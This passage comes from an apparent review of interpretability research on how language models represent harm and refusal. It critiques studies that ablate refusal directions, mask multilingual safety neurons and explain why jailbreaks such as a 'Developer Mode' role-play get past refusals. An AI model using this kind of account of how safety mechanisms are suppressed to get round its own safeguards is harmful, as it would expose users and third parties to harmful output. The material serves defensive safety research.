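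They tested whether these refusals resemble refusals of harmful requests by computing a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. In all six models whose activations they examined, this direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. It also predicted which disclosures the two models would refuse, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama. Suppressing refusal made both models engage more often but increased the share of replies with safety problems in five of six comparisons.

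Two other changes to the prompt reduced some models' refusals but had opposite effects on safety. When the researchers told Llama which suicide-related themes each Reddit post contained, its refusals fell from 12.9 to 1.2 per cent, but the share of replies with at least one problem rose from 55.5 to 71.8 per cent. Instructions developed with clinicians reduced safety problems in nearly all models and datasets, and also reduced refusals in the models that refused most.

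The clinicians' instructions also lowered the projection onto the refusal direction. In Phi-4-mini, restoring the projection on the Reddit posts raised refusals from 1.7 to 10.5 per cent, while only 3.7 per cent of replies had safety problems, compared with 44.7 per cent without the instructions. So the instructions improved the replies mostly by means other than the refusal direction. In Llama, restoring the projection did not bring refusals back.

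Goel and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the models interpret disclosures as harmful requests. A refused disclosure could have a high projection because the model misread it as a harmful request, or because words about suicide triggered a refusal without that misreading. A refusal alone is therefore not evidence that a model has recognised harmful intent.

Scoring the same disclosures on Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction, at the end of the user's message, could help distinguish these explanations. If refused disclosures scored higher than answered ones with similar wording, the model would probably be misclassifying them as harmful. If both groups scored low, the refusals would more likely come from a path from the subject to refusal that bypasses the harm node.

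## Testing whether a mapped location does the work

Suppose a map places "harmful request" at layer 17 of a chat model, with a strong edge from there to refusal. Researchers can check this by changing layer 17 while the model runs and seeing whether the reply changes as the map predicts. The result is easy to misread, because a model may keep refusing without a component it normally uses, or stop refusing because the change has damaged it in general.

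### What a test has to show

Researchers can test whether a location is necessary for refusal by removing what it represents while the model processes a request it normally refuses. They can test whether it is sufficient by copying that representation into the model as it processes a harmless request. Sufficiency also depends on the later layers, since a representation copied into layer 17 can trigger a refusal only if they respond to it as usual.

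Both tests need a control, because many large changes to the activations alter the reply, as Birardi and Paulo's random features did. If a random change stops refusals as often as the chosen change, the test provides no evidence about the chosen location.

The control has to match the real intervention in layer, tokens and size. Size is easy to get wrong when ablating a direction. If the cosine between an activation and the harm direction is 0.4, ablation removes $0.4^2$, or 16 per cent, of the activation's squared length. Ablating a random direction in $d$ dimensions removes only $1/d$ of it on average, which is about 0.02 per cent for $d = 4{,}096$. The random direction will therefore seem to have no effect because ablating it changes almost nothing. A fairer control subtracts a random vector as long as the part the real ablation removes.

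Finally, the model should keep its general ability and still answer harmless requests. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) train a version of Llama 3 8B that skips some layers for some tokens to save computation. The model still computes keys and values for the skipped tokens so that later tokens can attend to them. Without these keys and values, harmful responses on WildJailbreak rose from 30.2 to 68.8 per cent, but refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest also rose, from 4 to 66 per cent, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 66.6 to 0.8 per cent. Given this broad decline, the rise in harmful responses is weak evidence that the keys and values contain a safety mechanism.

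### When a backup hides a necessary component

A test for necessity can miss a component that does exactly what the map claims. As with patching, if either of two components can trigger the refusal alone, testing them one at a time misses both. A backup component may also become active only when the main one is removed.

Removing both components at once reveals the backup. Let $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_{AB}$ be the falls in the refusal rate after removing component A, component B or both, and define their interaction as

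$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B.$$

If A and B back each other up, $E_A = E_B = 0$ and $E_{AB} = 1$, so $I = 1$. If A instead feeds B and the model has no other route to refusal, removing A, B or both stops the refusal, so all three effects are 1 and $I = -1$. The sign of the interaction helps distinguish parallel routes from steps in a chain.

Testing every combination of components is difficult because there are so many. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three, and dividing the layers into heads, MLPs or features adds many more. Researchers usually have to choose in advance which groups of components to remove, and a backup component outside the group can still hide the effect of the removal.

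Refusal seems to be spread over many layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, erasing each layer's own refusal direction stops nearly all refusals, and exempting the layer whose direction works best by itself makes almost no difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks that other layers can back up that one, because the exempted layer can still add a refusal signal to the residual stream, which the next layer's intervention may then remove. The experiment shows that the exempted layer can't preserve refusals when the other layers' refusal directions are erased. To find out whether refusal depends on that layer, researchers would have to disable it and leave the others intact.

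### Restoring skipped layers

Li and Harris come closer to this test with FlexiDepth, an earlier layer-skipping version of Llama 3 8B. A small router selects which of layers 17 to 32 to run for each token. On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth gave harmful responses to 41.7 per cent of the harmful prompts, compared with 8.3 per cent for the original model. Li and Harris then restored the skipped layers, either while the model processed the prompt or while it generated the reply.

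They first restored all the skipped layers at once. Restoring them while the model processed the prompt reduced harmful responses to 9.6 per cent, whereas restoring them only during generation left harmful responses at 36.4 per cent. Restoring them during prompt processing also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 12.0 to 27.6 per cent, so part of the improvement may have come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. When FlexiDepth ran all layers in both phases, harmful responses fell to 7.6 per cent and refusals on XSTest to 7.2 per cent.

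Next they restored one layer at a time. In this test, the harmful-response rate was 50.0 per cent with no layer restored. Restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt lowered it to 21.9 per cent. Restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9 per cent, and restoring layer 32 left it unchanged. Restoring layer 18 only during generation also had no effect.

Li and Harris do not state how many prompts they used for this test, but the rates fit 32 or a multiple of 32. With 32 prompts, there would be 16 harmful responses without restoration, 7 with layer 18 or 20 restored, and 15 with layer 23 restored. Restoring layer 23 would then change the count by only one response, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 21.9 per cent rate at layers 18 and 20 would run from about 11 to 39 per cent. The drop at those two layers is probably still too large to be only chance. But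 these are among the best results from 16 layers in three conditions (prompt, generation and both), so a repeat on new prompts would probably show a smaller effect.

It is also unclear what the result implies for the original Llama, which never skips a layer. The effect of restoring a layer depends on how often FlexiDepth skips it. If the router nearly always runs layer 32, restoring that layer will change very little, however important it is. Layers 1 to 16 could not be tested this way, because FlexiDepth always runs them.

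The experiment is more informative about the difference between detecting that a request is harmful and acting on that information. A linear probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946, and restoring a later layer during the prompt can't change the activations at layer 16. So layers 18 and 20 must contribute something other than the harm information the probe had already found. In a set of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 classified 62 as harmful that the model still gave harmful answers to.

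Li and Harris also switched single layers on or off for individual prompts. In six cases, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case running a missing layer did the reverse. Another 170 refusals stayed the same. They take this as a sign that the intervention is selective. It also means only about 3 per cent of the refusals depended on the layer they switched, as we would expect if other layers can usually compensate.

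Another example includes controls that many studies lack. The researchers took the final token's layer 16 activation from a request to exploit login vulnerabilities and copied it into a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model began by saying that it could not provide tutorials, but then outlined the repairs. Copying the harmless request's own activation back into it changed nothing, and replacing that activation with a random vector of the same length did not produce the disclaimer. A single pair of prompts can't show how often this happens, but the controls make it unlikely that the disclaimer was just a reaction to a disturbed activation.

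### Late MLPs in a mediation study

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, point to later layers. They use causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. Their prompts come in pairs with few differences in wording, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They patch one component's activations from the harmless prompt into the harmful one and compute the indirect effect

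$$\text{IE}(M) = \|P_{\text{hf}} - P_{\text{hl}}\|_1 - \|P^*_{\text{hf}}(M) - P_{\text{hl}}\|_1.$$

$P_{\text{hf}}$ and $P_{\text{hl}}$ are the next-token probabilities after the harmful and the harmless prompt, and $P^*_{\text{hf}}(M)$ are the probabilities after the harmful prompt when component $M$ is replaced. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens and lies between 0 and 2. If replacing an MLP reduces the distance from 1.2 to 0.9, the MLP's indirect effect is 0.3.

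In six small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. Late MLPs had clearer effects than attention blocks. The size of the effect ranged from about 0.01 in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.25 in Qwen2.5 3B.

The results for whole layers are puzzling. Ganguli and Moraffah describe replacing every hidden state at a layer. Later layers compute their output only from these hidden states, so if the two prompts have the same number of tokens, a complete replacement at any layer should reproduce the harmless prompt's output exactly, and the indirect effect should be equally large at every layer. An effect near zero or below it suggests that the intervention replaced less than they describe, or that the tokens of the two prompts did not line up. The MLP results don't have this problem, because replacing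 one MLP's output leaves the rest of the residual stream in place.

A more general concern is that the outcome measured is next-token probabilities, which can change without a change in refusal. They can also differ between prompts about bombs and books because the topics call for different words. In the example that Ganguli and Moraffah examine in detail, the most likely next token after the harmful prompt changed from "calor" to "shelter" when they replaced layer 22. They interpret changes like this as a way past the model's safeguards, but neither word starts a refusal or an answer.

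Ganguli and Moraffah also replaced small blocks of neighbouring neurons. The effects were tiny, and most of the models had no statistically significant peak in the late layers. They conclude that a very sparse set of neurons controls harmful output. I think the result fits better with control spread over many neurons, because each block would then have only a small effect. If a few neurons were in control, replacing the block that contained them should have a large effect. The blocks may also have split up neurons that work together, since the method assumes that related neurons are next to each other.

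### Different tests, different layers

If one study points to middle layers and another to late MLPs, both findings can be correct, even for the same model. For example, a model might represent harm by layer 12, turn that representation into a refusal signal at layer 18, and produce the wording of the refusal at layer 27. A probe would then detect harm from layer 12 onwards. Skipping layer 18 could change whether the model refuses, and replacing the MLP at layer 27 could have the largest effect on the next word.

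The idea that models have dedicated safety layers predates these studies. A 2024 paper, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, called them the key to a model's security in its title. But a layer is critical only for a particular outcome. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) use "critical" for the layers in which fine-tuning matters most. They fine-tune a model, restore a few adjacent layers to their earlier weights, and measure how much the error on the fine-tuning task increases. The layers whose restoration increases the error most tend to be those where the activations changed most from layer to layer before fine-tuning.

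| Change to the model | Outcome | Layers that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Run one layer that FlexiDepth would skip | Whether the reply is harmful | 18 and 20 (only 17 to 32 tested) |
| Insert activations from a harmless prompt | Next-token probabilities | Late layers, especially their MLPs |
| Undo fine-tuning in adjacent layers | Error on the fine-tuning task | Those with the largest shifts in activations, 8 to 14 in Llama 2 7B Chat |

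The studies also use different models. Their results would contradict each other only if they had found different layers with the same model, prompts, intervention and outcome. Until someone runs that comparison, a map should record which test supports each location, so that readers can distinguish a layer that affects refusal from one that affects the next word.

### The smallest change that restores a refusal

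Averages over many prompts can hide differences in how jailbreaks work. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore look at one jailbreak at a time. Their method, LOCA, compares a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers. It then searches for a small set of changes to the jailbreak's activations that makes the model refuse.

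The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first pairs their tokens. It repeats or drops tokens of the original request until it is as long as the jailbreak. The tokens that the chat template adds after the request are the same in both prompts and need no adjustment. For each token $i$ and each SAE direction $v$ at the chosen layer, LOCA then estimates the effect of copying that one component from the original:

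$$d(i, v) = \left(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\right)\left((h^{\text{orig}}_i - h_i) \cdot v\right).$$

$D$ is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original request and those of the jailbreak, $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, and $h^{\text{orig}}_i$ is the matching activation from the original. Suppose $D$ falls by 0.4 for each unit added along $v$, and the original activation is 2 units further along $v$. The first factor is then −0.4 and the second is 2, so LOCA predicts that copying this component will reduce $D$ by 0.8.

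LOCA makes the change with the most negative prediction, runs the rest of the model and computes all the predictions again. Recomputing helps when two components carry the same information. Once LOCA has copied one, copying the other may add nothing, and the new predictions will reflect that. A ranking computed only once could put both at the top. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, LOCA did worse when it didn't recompute the predictions, and also when it averaged the derivatives over all tokens.

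Kumar and Ahuja needed six to eight changes on average in the early layers to restore a refusal on Llama 3.1 8B, and about nine from layer 36 onwards on Gemma 3 27B. The earlier methods of Lee and of Yeo generally failed even after 20 changes, although Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both to a task they were not designed for. These failures are also a rough control, because they show that 20 plausible changes are not enough to make a model refuse.

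A short list of changes does not identify a unique location. LOCA restored refusals in all the Llama cases by layer 7, and later layers required fewer changes. At layer 3, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request, but by layer 15 it mostly changed the template tokens after the request and punctuation within it. This shift is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the end of the template mainly reflect refusal. It also suggests that a map with one node per layer leaves out much of the movement between tokens.

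One jailbreak of Llama combined an instruction to act in a "Developer Mode" with a request for help obtaining illegal firearms. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal by strengthening a feature for harmful requests at a template token and weakening a feature for harmless programming questions at a punctuation mark. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak both suppressed the sense of harm and made the request look like a coding task. Their explanation at layer 3 was less clear because it involved five changes, the last of which strengthened a feature for harmless questions and should have made a refusal less likely. They suspect they misunderstood the feature.

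LOCA picks the best single change at each step, so the set it finds is small but may not be the smallest. It counts a refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches that of the original refusal. However, a reply can begin like a refusal and then comply, and Kumar and Ahuja report some failures of this measure. LOCA tests whether changes are sufficient to restore a refusal, so its results do not show that the jailbreak had to alter those features to succeed.

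### Locating a concept and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the plausible assumption that the best place to change something in a model is where a map shows the model represents it. They studied factual knowledge in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers.

Hase and colleagues located 652 facts by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the words "Space Needle" in a sentence about where the Space Needle is, which in their example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restores the original activations at a few adjacent layers. If the probability rises to, say, 0.5, those layers have recovered 54 per cent of the loss. They also edited the weights of one layer at a time, using a method called ROME, to make the model give a false answer.

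Editing a fact did not work better at the locations identified by tracing. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

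These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that layer, leaving tracing little else to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with three other editing methods and with other tasks, including erasing a fact. In all of these, tracing explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

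Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact, while editing tests where changing the weights can alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a fact is stored unless edits elsewhere work less well. The same applies to representations of harm. Ganguli and Moraffah added a steering vector at the three layers with the largest indirect effects and improved the model's defence by about 4 per cent. To support their map, they would also need to show that steering at three other layers works less well.

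An edit at the right location may still affect more than harm. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (ICML 2026) argues that models entangle harmful and benign concepts, so erasing the harmful ones damages the benign ones. An earlier version, *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presents this as a theorem. It claims that when the relation between activations and a concept may be nonlinear, any change that makes the activations fully independent of the concept distorts them more than replacing them all with their average, which would erase all the information in them.

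This claim is too strong as stated. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, one for harm and one for language, each with variance 1. Setting the harm coordinate to its average erases harm completely, leaves the language coordinate unchanged and causes an average squared distortion of 1. Setting both coordinates to their averages causes a distortion of 2.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by making a narrower claim. If the information worth keeping is statistically dependent on the concept, some of it also reveals the concept, so it is impossible to erase the concept completely and keep all of that information. For example, if most requests about locks in a dataset are harmful, the topic of locks is itself evidence of harm. Removing every trace of harm would then remove some information about the topic, including from a locksmith's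 question.

Researchers can still reduce the damage from erasure. In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) erase a concept in small steps and keep each step within the region that activations from natural inputs occupy. They report that their best version outperforms earlier nonlinear erasure methods.

Yang and colleagues retrain the model instead. They fine-tune it on replies that first name the concepts in a request, then check whether any are unsafe, and only then answer or refuse. They aim to gather the information about harm into a form that a linear intervention can remove. They report that jailbreaks then succeed much less often, including kinds absent from training, and that the model still performs well at mathematics and programming. But the retrained model may represent harm at different layers or along different directions, so a successful intervention on it doesn't confirm a map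 of the original model. Researchers would have to compute a new map for the retrained model.

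## Comparing maps between training runs, models and languages

Researchers can use a new map to see what training has changed only if they can compare it with the old one. If one chat model's map has an edge from "access without consent" to refusal and another model's map does not, the second model may lack that step. Its SAE may instead divide the activations into different features, or the annotator may have given the same features another name.

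### What has to be aligned

Nodes are easy to align when both maps use the same SAE on the same model, because each feature number then refers to the same vector in both. If the maps use different SAEs, researchers first have to match the features, for example by one-to-one assignment.

Layer numbers aren't comparable between models of different depth. One remedy is to use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the last layer's number. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar instead divide each model into an early, a middle and a late third. This makes Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, comparable to Gemma 2 9B, with 42. But it puts Llama's layers 22 and 31 in the same third, so a harm node and the refusal node it influences could be grouped together.

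Edge weights depend on how each feature is scaled. If an SAE stores a feature's decoder vector at twice the length, the feature's coefficient is half as large for the same activation, and its influence per unit on later features is twice as large. Multiplying the edge by the earlier feature's coefficient cancels this effect, but the edge still depends on the later feature's scale. Li removes both problems by giving every decoder vector length one. The typical size of activations can also differ between models, so it may be safer to compare edges by rank than by weight.

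Goel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini propose a separate list of concepts for each of their three models, so the concept names can differ even when the features do not. If Gemma's graph has a concept for hedging and Llama's does not, GPT-5 mini may simply have grouped similar features differently. The graph for Qwen also relied on another model's transcoders. Because the model, the transcoders and the concept list all changed at once, we can't tell from the graphs alone which of them caused a difference.

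Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Training a second SAE on the same model shows how much a map varies with the SAE. Annotating the same features twice shows how much it varies with the annotator. A difference between two models is evidence about the models only if it is clearly larger than both of these variations.

### Two SAEs for one model

An SAE's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M with different seeds but kept everything else the same, including the order of the data. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

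Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. If features recurred independently at this 30 per cent rate, a path through three of them would recur less than 3 per cent of the time.

Adding more training runs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs and SAEs with more active features overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones.

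Features that recurred in more runs tended to have better descriptions, but a clear description doesn't show that a feature will recur. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

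Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They think Balagansky and colleagues' earlier success in matching features between layers probably depended on this.

### Different features in the same space

A feature can fail to recur even if the second SAE represents the same information. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular features along the coordinate axes, and another has the features

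$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

These are also perpendicular to each other and span the same three-dimensional space. But no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the layer 7 residual stream. For each feature in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 that contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average share was about 0.75. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

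The average is much higher than the rates from Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies used different models and different parts of the network. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. Quoting a match rate without these details makes little sense.

Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

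The unstable features still had some structure, though, since together they occupied a similar subspace in every run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one SAE worked almost as well on another. This fits the example with the two sets of axes, in which training finds the same space each time but divides it differently.

Many unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation, which is mildly encouraging for a map of harm. But unstable features also tended to be rare, and requests for help with weapons are rare in ordinary training text. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test harm features separately, so anyone relying on one should check whether it recurs.

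They also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. A map built on such an SAE would probably be easier to reproduce.

### Translating a graph between seeds

If two SAEs divide the same space differently, it should be possible to translate a graph from one to the other by combining features. Li tested this on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M with six pairs of SAEs trained from different seeds. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 32 could be active at each position.

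Let $A$ and $B$ be two of these runs. Li approximates each decoder vector of $A$ by a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors of $B$, with no negative weights, and does the same for the encoder vectors:

$$D_A \approx D_B M, \qquad E_A \approx N E_B.$$

The matrices $M$ and $N$ contain the weights. Both SAEs describe the same model, so the Jacobian $J$ is the same for both, and the influence graph of $A$ becomes

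$$W_A = E_A J D_A \approx N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M.$$

If the approximations were exact, this would turn the graph of $B$ into that of $A$ without matching any individual features.

To measure how well it works, Li defines a graph reconstruction score. For a graph $W_t$ at position $t$ and its translation $\hat{W}_t$, the score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|W_t - \hat{W}_t\|_F^2}{\sum_t \|W_t\|_F^2},$$

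where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. Suppose a graph has two edges, with weights 3 and 4, and the translation gives 3 and 2. The squared error is 4 and the total is 25, so the score is 0.84. A perfect translation scores 1, and a graph with no edges scores 0. Large edges count for most of the score, so a weak edge that matters for refusal could disappear with hardly any effect on it.

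Li calculated the score on new text and averaged it over pairs of runs. Two more runs started from the same weights but saw the data in a different order.

| Part of the first run's graph | Translated from | Different seeds | Different data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | One-to-one matches | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph | Sparse combinations | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Active features only | All features of the second run | 0.85 | 0.85 |
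| Active features only | Active features of the second run | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Sparse combinations recover much more of the graph than one-to-one matches. Removing the one-to-one rule but still allowing only one feature per match only raised the score from 0.22 to 0.25. The score then rose steadily as Li allowed more features per match, reaching 0.57 with a limit of 32. Only a fifth of the decoder vectors had a close enough counterpart among the other run's individual features.

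Each combination could use up to 32 features, so some of the success could come from flexibility in fitting. But random combinations with the same number of features scored almost zero, and shuffling the second run's features gave scores below −0.5. In the strictest control, Li randomly rotated all the second run's vectors before fitting the combinations. This gave 0.13, which is the best baseline for the 0.57.

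The translation was also incomplete. About 29 per cent of the decoder vectors and 76 per cent of the encoder vectors did not reach the required accuracy, even with 32 features. The experiment covers only one small model with no refusal training.

### When a concept is missing from a map

The last two rows of the table matter for claims that a concept is absent. Most maps show only active features. When Li limited the second run's graph to active features, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.47, although the model and the text were the same.

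The loss comes from features that the second SAE leaves inactive. Suppose run $A$ has one feature with direction $a$, and run $B$ has two features with perpendicular directions $b_1$ and $b_2$, where $a = (b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Let each encoder vector equal its decoder vector, and suppose the activation contains $4a$. The feature in $A$ then has a score of 4, while the two in $B$ each have a score of $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. If the cutoff is 3 in both SAEs, the concept appears in the map from $A$ but not in the map from $B$.

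To test whether the missing features lie near the cutoff, Li added inactive features back in order of their scores. Adding the 10 per cent closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while adding a random 10 per cent recovered 11 per cent. But 10 per cent of the inactive features is about 1,600 at each layer, fifty times as many as were active, so the result does not mean that showing a few more features would make a map complete.

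Li looked at active features that had a near-identical counterpart in the other run, meaning one whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with their own. The counterpart was active at the same position 84 per cent of the time. In the remaining 16 per cent, only one of the two maps would show the concept.

The absence of a "harmful request" node from the map of a jailbreak isn't enough to conclude that the model failed to recognise the harm. The researcher should check the scores of inactive features that resemble the missing one, and repeat the analysis with another SAE. A probe on the full activation is also useful, because it doesn't depend on any cutoff. If all of these checks find nothing, it is much more plausible that the model failed to recognise the harm.

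### Safety pathways shared between languages

Comparing languages within one model avoids many of these problems, since the layers, weights and dictionary stay the same. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses MLP neurons as nodes, so it doesn't need SAEs. It compares English with nine languages in which models tend to be less safe, including Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

For each language, they first look for neurons that contribute strongly to refusals of jailbreak prompts but not to answers to ordinary questions. They then link neurons in adjacent layers in two ways. The first links neurons that are active together more consistently on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. The second links two neurons if setting the earlier one to its average on ordinary prompts changes the later one more than altering random neurons does. A language's links form its safety pathways,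 and those that also appear in English are its shared pathways.

Miao and colleagues tested the pathways by replacing the activation of each neuron in them with its average on ordinary prompts. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random pathways. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded in languages other than English, with the results for the random controls in brackets.

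| Model and benchmark | No change | All safety pathways | Shared pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 60.3 (34.3) | 52.7 (31.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 61.2 (41.2) | 53.7 (41.1) |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 82.7 (32.7) | 91.7 (32.3) |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 77.4 (45.1) | 79.0 (44.1) |

The gap between the real and the random pathways is large, so these neurons matter for refusal. But the control matches their number and not their general importance, and random neurons may contribute little to any reply. A harder test would compare them with neurons that are just as influential on an unrelated task.

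In Qwen, masking only the shared pathways produces more harmful replies than masking the full set, which is odd because the full set includes those pathways. Some of the remaining neurons may help the model comply, or masking the full set may make more replies incoherent, so that fewer count as harmful. In either case, the full set does more than support refusal.

The masking also tests only the neurons, not the links between them. Miao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for the links. On AdvBench-x, fine-tuning only the parameters tied to the pathways cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma 2 9B from 3.8 to 0.2 per cent, while a method that targets individual safety neurons cut it to 1.0 per cent. But as the results on editing facts showed, a successful change to the weights is weak evidence about where a model normally does something.

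### Harm features and language features

Upadhyaya and Sikdar reached a different conclusion about English. They analysed three chat models in eight languages and selected, for each layer and language, the five SAE features that best predicted a harmful reply. In the late layers of all three models, the English features had the least in common with those of other languages.

This need not contradict Miao and colleagues, who describe the shared pathways as a small part of the total, because a small overlap can still have a large effect. The studies also differ in method, since one looks for neurons that support refusals and the other for features that predict harmful replies. The prompts may matter too, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar translated their questions from English, which was therefore the only language with original wording.

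They measured overlap in two ways, with very different results. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of features two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. For sets of five, one shared feature gives 1/9, or 0.11, and two give 0.25, so a single change in the ranking can more than double the result. The other measure takes the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match in the other set. In Qwen, the features for harm and those for Hindi had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.09 in the late layers but a cosine similarity of 0.57, so comparing them by feature number alone would have missed most of the relation.

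Interventions suggest that the cosines reflect something in the models. In one experiment at layer 19, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the features that predict harmless replies in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones.

| Model | Cosine similarity, Vietnamese and Chinese features | Fall in share of lines in Vietnamese (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.4 |
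| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 61.3 |

The method also replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which could itself damage the output. A further check makes this a less likely cause of the shift in language. When the method used harm features perpendicular to the language features, the replies stayed in Vietnamese, though harmful replies fell by less.

The three models are harder to compare. Upadhyaya and Sikdar report that harm and language are closely related in the late layers of Llama and Qwen but largely separate in Gemma, and they attribute the difference to the models. But they trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen and used Gemma Scope for Gemma, so the SAEs could also explain the difference. Training the same kind of SAE on all three models would separate the two explanations.

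Relative depth doesn't put the models in a consistent order either. The best layer for predicting a harmful reply to an English prompt was 61 per cent of the way through Llama, 78 per cent through Qwen and 98 per cent through Gemma. For Chinese prompts, it was 100 per cent through Llama, 89 per cent through Qwen and 68 per cent through Gemma. By this measure, Gemma represents harm later than Llama for English prompts but earlier for Chinese ones.

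### One model, two maps of its layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, studied Llama 3.1 8B in 18 languages, using 36,000 harmful requests. They scaled the attention and MLP of one layer up or down by the same proportion and counted the safe replies. The layer's sensitivity is the difference between the two counts,

$$S_l = |C_l^{+} - C_l^{-}|.$$

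Sensitivity peaked at layer 8 in many languages. Other peaks were more language-specific, such as those at layers 12 to 14 for Japanese and Korean, and at layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. The second and third most sensitive layers were often nearly as sensitive as the first.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar found almost no information about harmful replies in the early third of the same model, which includes layer 8. As before, a concept can be readable in different layers from those where an intervention has the largest effect. Layer 8 may do general processing that later layers rely on to recognise harm.

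The sensitivity measure can also overlook important layers. If scaling a layer up and scaling it down both reduce the number of safe replies from 900 to 700, the difference between the two results is zero. Li and colleagues normalise their results within each language, so every language has a clear peak, even if no layer matters much for that language.

They then inspected SAE features that were active on harmful requests. At layer 3, these features mostly reflected individual words; at layer 7, concrete situations such as making a bomb; at layer 11, deception and illicit requests; and at layer 15, broader categories of prohibited content. This order is plausible, but it is based on the labels of selected features.

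A more practical test used several layers to find training examples that weaken a model's safety. The researchers filtered out the examples with the highest risk scores, fine-tuned four models on the rest and counted harmful replies. Using several layers worked better than the best single-layer method for three of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had the most detailed map, the two methods were almost equal, with 31.8 and 31.5 per cent as many harmful replies as random selection.

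### Before and after safety training

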